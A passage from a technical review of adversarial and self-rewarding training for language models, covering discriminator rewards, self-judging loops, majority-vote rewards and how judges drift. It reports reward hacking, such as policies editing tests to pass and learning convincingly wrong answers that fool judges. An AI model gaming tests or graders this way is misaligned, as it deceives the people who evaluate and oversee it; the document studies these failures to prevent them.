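Under VARL, hacking also rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise hacks once they had become common. The formula for $D^*$ fits this explanation. About 10% of the demonstrations were hacks, so if 90% of the policy's passing answers are hacks, the best discriminator scores a hack at $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$ and an honest solution at 0.9.

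But the same formula implies that the pressure against hacking stops too early. When hacks make up 10% of passing answers, as they do among the demonstrations, hacks and honest passes both score 0.5. Hacking would still earn more reward on average, since an edited test always passes and an honest attempt may not. The ideal theory therefore puts the hacking rate above 10% of passing answers, well above the 1% that Damani and colleagues measured. The hacks in the demonstrations came from a different model, o4-mini, so the discriminator may have been able to tell them from the policy's own. The run may also have been too short to reach the fixed point, since one pass through 15,000 puzzles at 128 per step takes only about 117 steps.

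Adding the two rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for fixing bugs in code, but worse on Countdown-Code. When the rewards are added, a hack that the discriminator recognises still gets the full point for passing.

### Restricting what the discriminator reads

Damani and colleagues also trained models to write stories, and checked them by whether another language model preferred their stories to a human story. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The policy's stories then swung widely in length, and the reward from the check stayed lower. This resembles the Dirac-GAN, with length as the policy's one parameter.

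The remedy was to show the discriminator only a language model's summary of each story's plot, style and tone. Training became more stable and the reward rose. Summaries remove many of the surface details that a discriminator could use to tell two sets of texts apart without comparing their quality. For code, it was enough to remove the model's reasoning and show the discriminator only the final program.

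A discriminator that sees only summaries has the limitation Ho and Ermon describe for rewards built from chosen features. A policy can match the expert on everything in the summary and still differ in everything the summary leaves out. If the summaries don't record clumsy sentences, the discriminator doesn't discourage the policy from writing them, and only the automatic check and the KL penalty can.

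### Instability that remains

None of these measures guarantees convergence. Damani and colleagues say that careful engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it. Their story-writing models, which start from Llama, also needed a KL penalty to train stably.

RARO was stable on mathematics, but on poetry the rewards of both policy and critic oscillated. The score on held-out prompts also oscillated, although it rose overall. Cai and colleagues leave open how much of the oscillation reflects real ambiguity, since a poem can be good in several styles. The tie reward may also have contributed. For poetry they set it to 0.5, which is what a critic earns on average by guessing between two indistinguishable poems, so the critic had no reason to declare a tie rather than guess.

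Published results may not show such swings, because Cai and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best validation score. This is reasonable if the score is trustworthy, but a developer who uses a discriminator because they have no such score can't choose when to stop training this way.

Co-training also takes longer. RARO's training steps took 15% to 32% longer than steps with a verifier, and it needed more of them on Countdown because the critic has to learn to tell the policy's answers from the expert's before its judgments are useful.

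### The expert as a ceiling

At the fixed point, the policy reproduces the expert's distribution of answers, including the mistakes. If the policy improves on the expert, the discriminator can tell them apart again. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and the policy 99%. The best discriminator then scores the policy's correct answers at $0.9/(0.9+0.99) = 0.48$ and its wrong answers at $0.1/(0.1+0.01) = 0.91$, so it would reward the policy for making more mistakes.

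Real discriminators often can't detect mistakes this well, which further limits how good the policy can get. In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, training on the discriminator's score alone taught a model to make small, human-looking edits but did not improve its accuracy. The size of an edit is easier to see than its correctness, which has to be worked out. A policy trained this way copies the qualities its judge can recognise, which may not include the most important ones.

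Published results give little evidence that students surpass their experts. GPT-4o gave GAD's 14-billion-parameter student a score of 52.1 on the main test set and its teacher 51.7, but the student's answers were a third longer, which may have influenced the grading. RARO's poems lost three-quarters of their comparisons with the human originals.

A verifier removes the ceiling only for what it can check. VARL raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50% to 65%, because a wrong fix earned no reward even if it looked human, and kept the edits about as small as human ones. In story writing, VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifier alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Whether the discriminator helped or hurt the stories depends on whether human writing is the right standard.

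## Letting a model reward its own answers

After an initial stage, self-rewarding training also works without the expert. A single language model writes answers, scores them and trains on its own scores. The policy and the judge share one set of weights, so every update to the policy also changes the judge.

### Three rounds of self-rewarding

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the procedure with Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 good human answers to user requests and on 1,630 examples of judging, each with a justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote these example verdicts, and Yuan and colleagues kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as human raters had. The result is the round-one model. Each later round has five steps:

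1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, giving points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average is the answer's reward.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards form a preference pair. A tie produces no pair.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the trained model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

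The table shows the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Round | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The judge improved even though no step after round one trained it to judge. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is itself an instruction-following task, so a model that follows instructions better also judges better. But most of the judge's improvement came from human data. The examples of judging had raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3 points.

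Some of the gain in win rate may come from longer answers, which graders tend to favour. The model did not get better at maths, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They also used a separate model, Claude 2, to compare answers from successive checkpoints and help them decide when to stop each round, so the results do not show how training would have gone with only the model's own verdicts.

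### Judging the judgments

A judge that improves only as a side effect of training the policy may soon limit the policy's progress. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore gives the same model a third role, the meta-judge, which evaluates the judge's judgments. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scores each answer 11 times and justifies each score. For each prompt, the meta-judge takes the answer whose scores vary most, compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, and picks the more accurate one in each pair. The best and worst judgments become a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of answers. To limit answer length, the method uses the shortest high-scoring answer as the preferred one and the longest low-scoring answer as the rejected one.

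Over four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%. After three rounds the two methods were at 35.5% and 34.9%, so most of the gap opened in the last round. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

The judge trained only in the first two rounds, and by then the meta-judge had become badly biased toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge picked the higher one 63% of the time in round one and 98% in round two. The judge learned to give high scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Good answers are hard to tell apart when their scores bunch up at the top of the scale.

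Nothing outside the model corrects the meta-judge, so its bias passes to the judge. The evidence that the judge improved is also mixed. On pairs of answers where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the judge agreed with GPT-4 56% of the time before any training, and guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 57% after four rounds of meta-rewarding. With ordinary self-rewarding instead, it fell to 53%.

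### Why the training signal fades

Self-rewarding can also stall because the answers in each pair become too similar. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, point out that the preferred and rejected answers both come from the current model, so the rejected answers improve along with the preferred ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds and had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, score the pairs. The score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold.

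The gradient of the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ shows why this matters:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\hat r$ measures how much more strongly the model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ than the reference model does, and the factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ lies between 0 and 1. One term in the square brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer, and the other lowers that of the rejected one. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most $C\,\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers and $C$ depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the two terms cancel and the gradient shrinks.

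Two answers can also be equally good but differ in wording. The gradient then stays large, but its direction depends on a nearly random label. Suppose the judge's error in comparing two answers has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The judge labels 90% of pairs correctly when the true gap is 0.9 points, but 56% when it is 0.1 points.

The remedy takes the two answers in each pair from models at different stages of training. The initial model also answers each prompt, and its worst answer replaces the current model's worst as the rejected one if it scores lower. DPO then trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs. If the future model's best answer scores above the current model's best, it becomes the preferred answer. The current model scores all the answers and then trains on the final pairs.

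Each round trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compare two rounds of their method with four ordinary rounds.

| Method | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 0 | 6.0% | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.7% | 19.9% | 8.8% |
| Past model only | 4 | 29.1% | 25.7% | 13.4% |
| Past and future models | 2 | 29.4% | 27.9% | 14.6% |

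Most of the gain comes from using the initial model's answers as the rejected ones. The gain was smaller for Llama-3.1-70B, whose length-adjusted win rate was 38.7% with the new method and 35.6% without it. Using a separate judge, AutoJ-13B, instead of the model's own verdicts improved both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, so clearer contrasts between chosen and rejected answers do not fully make up for a weak judge. Clearer contrasts may also keep the gradient large after the model has stopped improving, because its current answers will still differ from the initial model's.

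### A convergence theorem

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that an idealised self-rewarding loop converges. Instead of writing a verdict, the model rewards each answer with the log-probability that it assigns to that answer, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. The KL penalty measures the distance from the current model. Putting this reward into the closed form from the opening section gives the exact update:

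$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\;\pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Each round raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one, so likely answers become more likely. (Fu and colleagues state their objective with $1/\beta$ as the weight of the penalty, which would make the power $1+\beta$, but their training loss and proof use the version given here.)

Progress depends on how confident the model already is. Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the answer that the model finds most likely in round $t$. The policy condition number is

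$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

If the favourite answer has probability 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the rest, then $\kappa = 51$. For long answers, $\kappa$ can be enormous. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.95 has a total probability of about 1 in 28,500.

A single round can fail if $\kappa_0$ is large. Fu and colleagues show that, on the hardest problems, any algorithm that trains on $n$ examples leaves some prompts on which the new model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most one-half. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of such prompts is at least

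$$\left(\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}\right)^{1/2},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from. At such low confidence, greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, may miss the most likely answer.

After $T$ rounds, some prompts may remain on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, the share of such prompts is at most

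$$\frac{u + v_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad u = c^{-1/2}, \qquad v_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

The constants $c$ and $\gamma$ come from the assumptions below. The starting model enters only through $v_T$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem requires $\beta$ to be at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and makes three main assumptions:

- Realizability: training can represent the model that the exact update would produce.
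- Minimum confidence: on every prompt and in every round, the favourite answer has probability at least $c > 0$.
- Margin: on every prompt and in every round, the favourite answer is at least $e^\gamma$ times as likely as the runner-up, with $\gamma > 0$.

Fu and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that repeated rounds overcome a very uncertain start, although they conclude that iteration overcomes a poor one. Their second assumption also applies to the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and $v_T$ is never larger than $u$. Removing $v_T$ can therefore at most halve the bound.

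The bound is also weak for long answers. Suppose the 200-token answer above sets the minimum confidence, and take $n = 10{,}000$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 17, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Confidence in a wrong answer

The theorem guarantees that the model becomes confident in its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer probability 0.6 and the right one 0.4, and each exact round raises the probabilities to the power 1.5 and rescales them to sum to 1. This power corresponds to $\beta = 2$ here and to $\beta = 0.5$ in the other version of the objective. Over five rounds, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.65, 0.71, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.96. The condition number for this prompt improves from 1.67 to 1.05 while accuracy falls from 40% to 4%.

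This happens much faster with the small $\beta$ that the theorem requires. When $\beta = 0.01$, the power is 101, and after one exact round the odds are about $6 \times 10^{17}$ to 1 in favor of the wrong answer.

Majority voting has the same effect. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse a reward of 1 for answers that match the most common one among the model's samples and 0 for the rest. An exact update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. They prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if that answer never changes and every update makes it more likely.

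He and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. But training on any one of six problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong led the model to solve two problems outside its training data that it had previously got wrong.

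### When sharpening helps

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. Training shifts probability towards answers that the model itself scores highly. This can't add information the model lacks, but it can make good answers easier to find.

Suppose a model starts an answer with token A 60% of the time, then chooses equally among three continuations. It starts with token B the other 40% of the time, then chooses one particular continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer whose probability is 0.2, although the most likely complete answer starts with B and has probability 0.36. Sharpening with $\beta = 0.5$ raises the probability of this most likely answer to 0.66. The two problems that training corrected in He and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, because greedy decoding gave a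 wrong answer while the sampled answer with the highest reward was usually right.

In their main analysis, Huang and colleagues freeze the judge by fixing the reward as the log-probability under the starting model. The optimal policy raises the starting model's probabilities to the power $1+1/\beta$, the same power as in one round of the loop Fu and colleagues study. The worst-case number of samples needed grows with the same quantity, $\kappa_0$, which Huang and colleagues call the coverage coefficient.

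Whether sharpening improves accuracy depends on how often the model's most likely answer is correct. Suppose every prompt has one right and one wrong answer, and the most likely answer always has a probability of 0.6. If that answer is right on 70% of prompts, the model answers correctly 54% of the time before sharpening and 70% after complete sharpening. If it is right on only 40% of prompts, accuracy falls from 48% to 40%.

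Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling up to 50 answers and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every model and task they tried, but it did not always beat greedy decoding. Accuracy sometimes fell as they drew more samples, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to indicate quality, or because the most likely answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Training Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, on the selected answers raised its accuracy by 19% relative to greedy decoding on a set of harder maths problems, but by only 2% on GSM8K, using the best checkpoint of each run.

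Sharpening can also correct a model that favours a wrong answer, if the reward is the model's own verdict and the model checks answers better than it writes them. Suppose the earlier model, which gives the right answer probability 0.4, approves right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, and each approval gives a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, one exact round multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^{(0.9-0.2)/0.5}$, or about 4.1, and raises its probability to 0.73.

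For some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than producing one. In an example from He and colleagues, finding a formula for an integral can be hard, but testing one takes only a few numerical evaluations. However, the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models are not always better at checking answers than at writing them, and that this depends on the difficulty of the problem and on which models write and check the answer. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. The model taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people, but its own feedback was not good enough for it to progress to puzzles with six to eight.

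Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how accurate the verdicts need to be in one setting. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer safely, using its own yes-or-no verdicts, and compared these with GPT-5's verdicts. They lowered the agreement by flipping some of the verdicts that matched, while keeping the model and training method the same. At the start, GPT-5 approved 89.9% of the model's answers.

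| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in approved answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no verdicts flipped) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 76.3% | −6.1 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

Training stopped helping at about 80% agreement, but this threshold depends on the model and task. A high agreement rate can also be misleading, because a judge that approved every answer here would agree with GPT-5 about 90% of the time but give the model no training signal.

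Zhu and colleagues also repeated the training with a frozen judge. At 72.1% agreement, both versions shared the first update. Over the next two rounds, the share of approved answers fell by a further 12.8 points when the model kept judging itself and by 0.1 points with the frozen judge. Updating the judge prevented a collapse in Hong and colleagues' maths experiment, but a rule supplied correct labels at every step of that experiment. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the judge changed only through training on its own verdicts.

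## Why self-rewarded training drifts, and what keeps it tied to the truth

Researchers have tracked what self-rewarded training does to true quality by comparing the model's reward with reference answers that the training loop never uses.

### Rewarding the majority answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, without reference answers. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems, and the answers that matched the majority earned the reward.

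With two of the three training sets, accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly matched the best results from training with the true answers. With the third, harder set, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy at first rose just as quickly. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with the true answers finally reached, and then collapsed.

The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped when the model collapsed. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This policy maximizes the reward because 32 identical answers always agree.

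The theory in the previous section assumes that each problem's majority answer stays the same, and predicts only that this answer will grow more common. A network that shares its weights across thousands of problems can break that assumption, since one answer to everything may be easier to learn than thousands of different ones. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a single competition, it settled on an answer to each, the reward stopped changing the model, and accuracy held up.

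They found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- Stop early. True answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174 of them, were enough to find a stopping point close to the peak.
- Fix the labels. The starting model's majority answers, computed once and stored, gave similar accuracy and stable training. A single answer to everything earns little against fixed labels, because it matches few of them.
- Train on easier problems. With the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy held up for three passes through the data and reached about the level of training on the full set with true answers. Choosing the problems by how strongly the model's own answers agreed worked too, and needs no labels.

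### A check that the judge never sees

Most self-rewarding systems have the model judge each answer instead of taking a majority vote. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) audited such a loop on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each iteration, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, accepted or rejected each one without a reference answer, and trained with DPO to prefer the accepted ones. Zhou then checked the model's answers to 1,319 test problems against the correct answers. This check is called the hidden anchor because neither the policy nor the judge sees it.

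Self-training raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% after. When Zhou kept DPO and the same data but rewarded answers that matched the reference answers, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 points. The inflation was therefore caused by the judge's verdicts rather than by DPO.

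Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose, by making the policy answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - a\,m \ \le\ 1-a.$$

A policy that is right 84% of the time can't have a gap above 0.16, however bad its judge. When Zhou let the policy reason, its accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. So the large gap is a warning about tasks the policy usually fails.

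Even there, drift is not certain. With Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none.

### How rare errors become common ones

A judge can look reliable before training and still cause drift. Suppose that 40% of a policy's answers are right, 54% are clumsily wrong and 6% are convincingly wrong. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of the clumsy ones and all of the convincing ones, so it accepts only 19% of wrong answers overall. With acceptance as the reward, the closed form from the opening section gives the best policy for each KL penalty:

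| | Right | Clumsily wrong | Convincingly wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 54% | 6% | 19% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 71% | under 0.1% | 29% | nearly all |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 4% | almost none | 96% | all |

Moderate training removes the clumsy errors and raises accuracy. Further training favours the convincing errors over the right answers, and accuracy collapses. The judge doesn't change in this example, but its error rate rises because the policy now writes the errors that the judge misses.

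Self-judging makes such errors more likely. A model that has learned a rule incorrectly may both write a mistake and approve it for that reason, and training on that approval can reinforce the incorrect rule.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for majority voting in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. Suppose ten of 16 answers agree and four others agree on something else. If the ten are right, every reward is correct. If the ten are wrong and the four are right, 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. A more confident model therefore gets more accurate rewards where it is right and less accurate ones where it is wrong.

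Tan and colleagues also corrupted correct rewards in a controlled way while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, because it teaches the model the mistake rather than just weakening a good update. In their runs with real self-rewarding methods, the errors accumulated and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

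Strong models also have trouble spotting their own errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether two frontier models could tell correct programs from wrong ones that pass their tests, when each model had written the code itself. The models ranked a correct program above a wrong one 62% and 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They managed 89% and 79% on code from a much smaller model, but those were different programs, so the gap doesn't measure how much the models favour their own code.

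Self-judging can still work when checking is easy. In *RLSR* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model judged its own solutions to simple integrals, with false-positive and false-negative rates of about 10% each. It kept getting better at solving them, although it gradually accepted more wrong answers.

### Why adding judges did not help

An obvious remedy is to have other models score the answers. Zhou did this with several models for the 4-billion-parameter policy, although training had used only the policy's own judgments.

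| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one run. Over three runs, the panel of three accepted 65% of wrong answers on average after training.

If the three judges on the panel made independent mistakes, multiplying their rates of accepting wrong answers would give 24% before training and 47% after. Shared errors therefore account for much of the panel's weakness at the start. After training, the larger problem is that each judge alone accepts most wrong answers, because the policy had learned to write errors that convince language models in general.

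Zhou's explanation is that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose that no judge becomes less likely to accept a wrong answer as it looks more plausible, and that the judges have nothing else in common. If $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the shares of wrong answers that the three judges accept separately, the share that all three accept satisfies

$$f_{\text{panel}} \ge f_1 f_2 f_3.$$

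The right side is the rate for judges whose mistakes are independent, so the panel does no better than independent judges would. No voting rule that favours answers with more approvals can reject an answer that every judge approves.

Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%.

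### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then changed what the judge, Qwen3-4B, had to do before giving its verdict. When told to recompute the solution with the policy's answer in view, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a 128-problem test. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%.

A judge that commits to an answer independently accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The judge solved 93% of problems, so the limit is 7%. The rate with the recompute prompt was ten times that, which suggests that the judge's supposed recalculation was following the answer it was shown.

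The method also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented drift, but the policy's accuracy barely changed.

This test favours the method because the judge, which could reason, solved 93% of problems, while the policy, which could not, solved 20%. If the same model did both jobs under the same conditions, an answer's chance of a match would be the probability that the model gives that answer. Rewarding matches would then reward the model's most likely answers, as majority voting does.

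Zhou's results on programming problems also depended on the judge's ability. Without any training, Zhou selected the judge's favourite among up to 16 programs and measured the gap between the judge's pass rate and the results of hidden tests. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. It increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong.

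*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found this with a frontier judge too. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and the best two from each round seeded the next. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Committing first, two runs |
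|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading written durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 |

On the second task, the judge's own solution accepted malformed input. In one run, the programs ended up scoring 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's solution.

Gozel suggests first having the judge solve some of the tasks and comparing its answers with a reference, which takes little compute. The judge failed the duration task in all three attempts and solved the interval task in only one of three, so the perfect result on the interval task depended partly on the judge's committed solution happening to be correct. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task every time and was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs even with ordinary judging. Since a larger model isn't always safer, designers should test the judge on the actual task.

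### Voting across several policies

Tan and colleagues' method, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), has two policies solve each problem and pools their votes. The policies train on different problems so their mistakes don't become identical. The reward depends on the pooled vote's confidence, and training uses fewer of the majority's answers when confidence is low. At the end, RLER merges the two policies' weights into one model.

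The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six maths benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy | At least one right answer in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| The model's written verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of answers that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Voting across policies did much better than written verdicts and nearly as well as true answers. Zhou's panel may have failed where RLER succeeded because the panel's judges reacted to an answer they were shown, while each RLER policy worked out its own.

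RLER's reward uses no outside signal, however. The last column shows that every method without true answers left the model less likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts, even though it gave its most common answer more consistently. Pooling also can't correct a mistake that both policies make. When the pooled majority was wrong, the average error in the rewards was still 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 if training had used every answer.

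### Filtering the tasks or grounding the reward

Some systems also write their own training problems, so outside information can enter through the choice of problems as well as through the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the two. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, proposes short Python programs and then predicts what they print. The outside signal comes from a Python interpreter, which can do two jobs:

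- As a filter, it admits a program to the training data only if the program runs and prints the same output twice.
- As a source of reward, it pays the solver for predicting the true output. Without it, each prediction earns the share of the solver's 16 predictions that agree with it.

The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's answer fails to match a reference, which is either the true output or the output the proposer claims. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language where every valid program has exactly one output. The table gives final accuracy; starting accuracy was about 14% for Python and 53% for the tiny language.

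| Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Tiny language, filter on | Tiny language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| True output | Own claim | – | 0.6% | – | 58% |
| Agreement | True output | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Agreement | Own claim | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

With the filter on, removing the true outputs from both rewards lowered the Python score by only 4 points. With the filter off, every Python run collapsed. The agreement reward rose nearly to its maximum within about 200 steps, while accuracy fell to zero. Rewarding true outputs didn't prevent the collapse, because the data filled up with programs whose output changes from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn.

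Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable, and that no reward they tested is enough without it. The second conclusion holds only for Python. In the tiny language, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without a filter, because the language already guarantees a single output.

The first half doesn't apply to other tasks either. The DAPO problems have definite answers, so this kind of filter would have little to remove, yet the agreement reward still collapsed in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. Pu and colleagues used a KL penalty ten times as large and trained for at most 700 steps, which may partly explain the difference. A filter stops the model from training on questions without an answer, but it can't correct a confident wrong answer to a good question.

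The filter also has to be strict. When 5% of the failed programs got through, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training data rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although test accuracy hardly moved. When 40% got through, test accuracy on predicting outputs fell to 0.4%. An average that included other kinds of test did not show this drop and stayed slightly above its starting value.

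Surprisingly, without the filter, Python runs with an agreement reward collapsed faster when the proposer had access to true outputs. Pu and colleagues think this proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver could reach agreement more easily. But in the tiny language, final scores were higher with access (38%) than without (18%), so this explanation needs more testing.

### Teaching the judge with checked answers

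Outside information can also go into the judge's training. *URPO* (2025) uses GRPO to train one model to both answer and evaluate, on a mixture of three kinds of data. Human preferences and problems with checkable answers supply the outside signal, and open-ended instructions extend training to tasks that have neither. In experiments that varied the mixture, a balance of all three was important for a well-rounded model, and including checkable problems made the model a more accurate evaluator. This fits the results on committing first, since a model that solves more problems has a better basis for judging answers to them.

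### A frozen judge with changing criteria

Open-ended answers can't be checked by exact match, so some systems have the model write down what a good answer should contain. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a single 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to write both the answers and a rubric, a short list of weighted criteria, for each question. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters scores the answers against the rubric. Training alternates between writing answers and writing rubrics every 50 steps.

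The rubric writer trains on pairs of answers, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and assumes that the newer answer is better. Its reward is

$$0.7\,\big(J(r,y_{\mathrm{new}}) - J(r,y_{\mathrm{old}})\big) + 0.3\,F(r),$$

where $J$ is the judge's score under rubric $r$, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. If the policy has drifted, this reward favours criteria that approve of the drift.

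Li and colleagues describe the method as self-improvement without external supervision. An earlier abstract, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, specifies that it needs no human annotation, external reward model or stronger teacher. It is true that no one labels answers during the run and that the judge is smaller than the policy. But several components come from outside the loop:

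- The judge is a separate trained model that turns answers into scores, which is what a reward model does.
- About 271,000 prompts come from an existing collection that other developers assembled for preference training.
- A program checks the format of every rubric.

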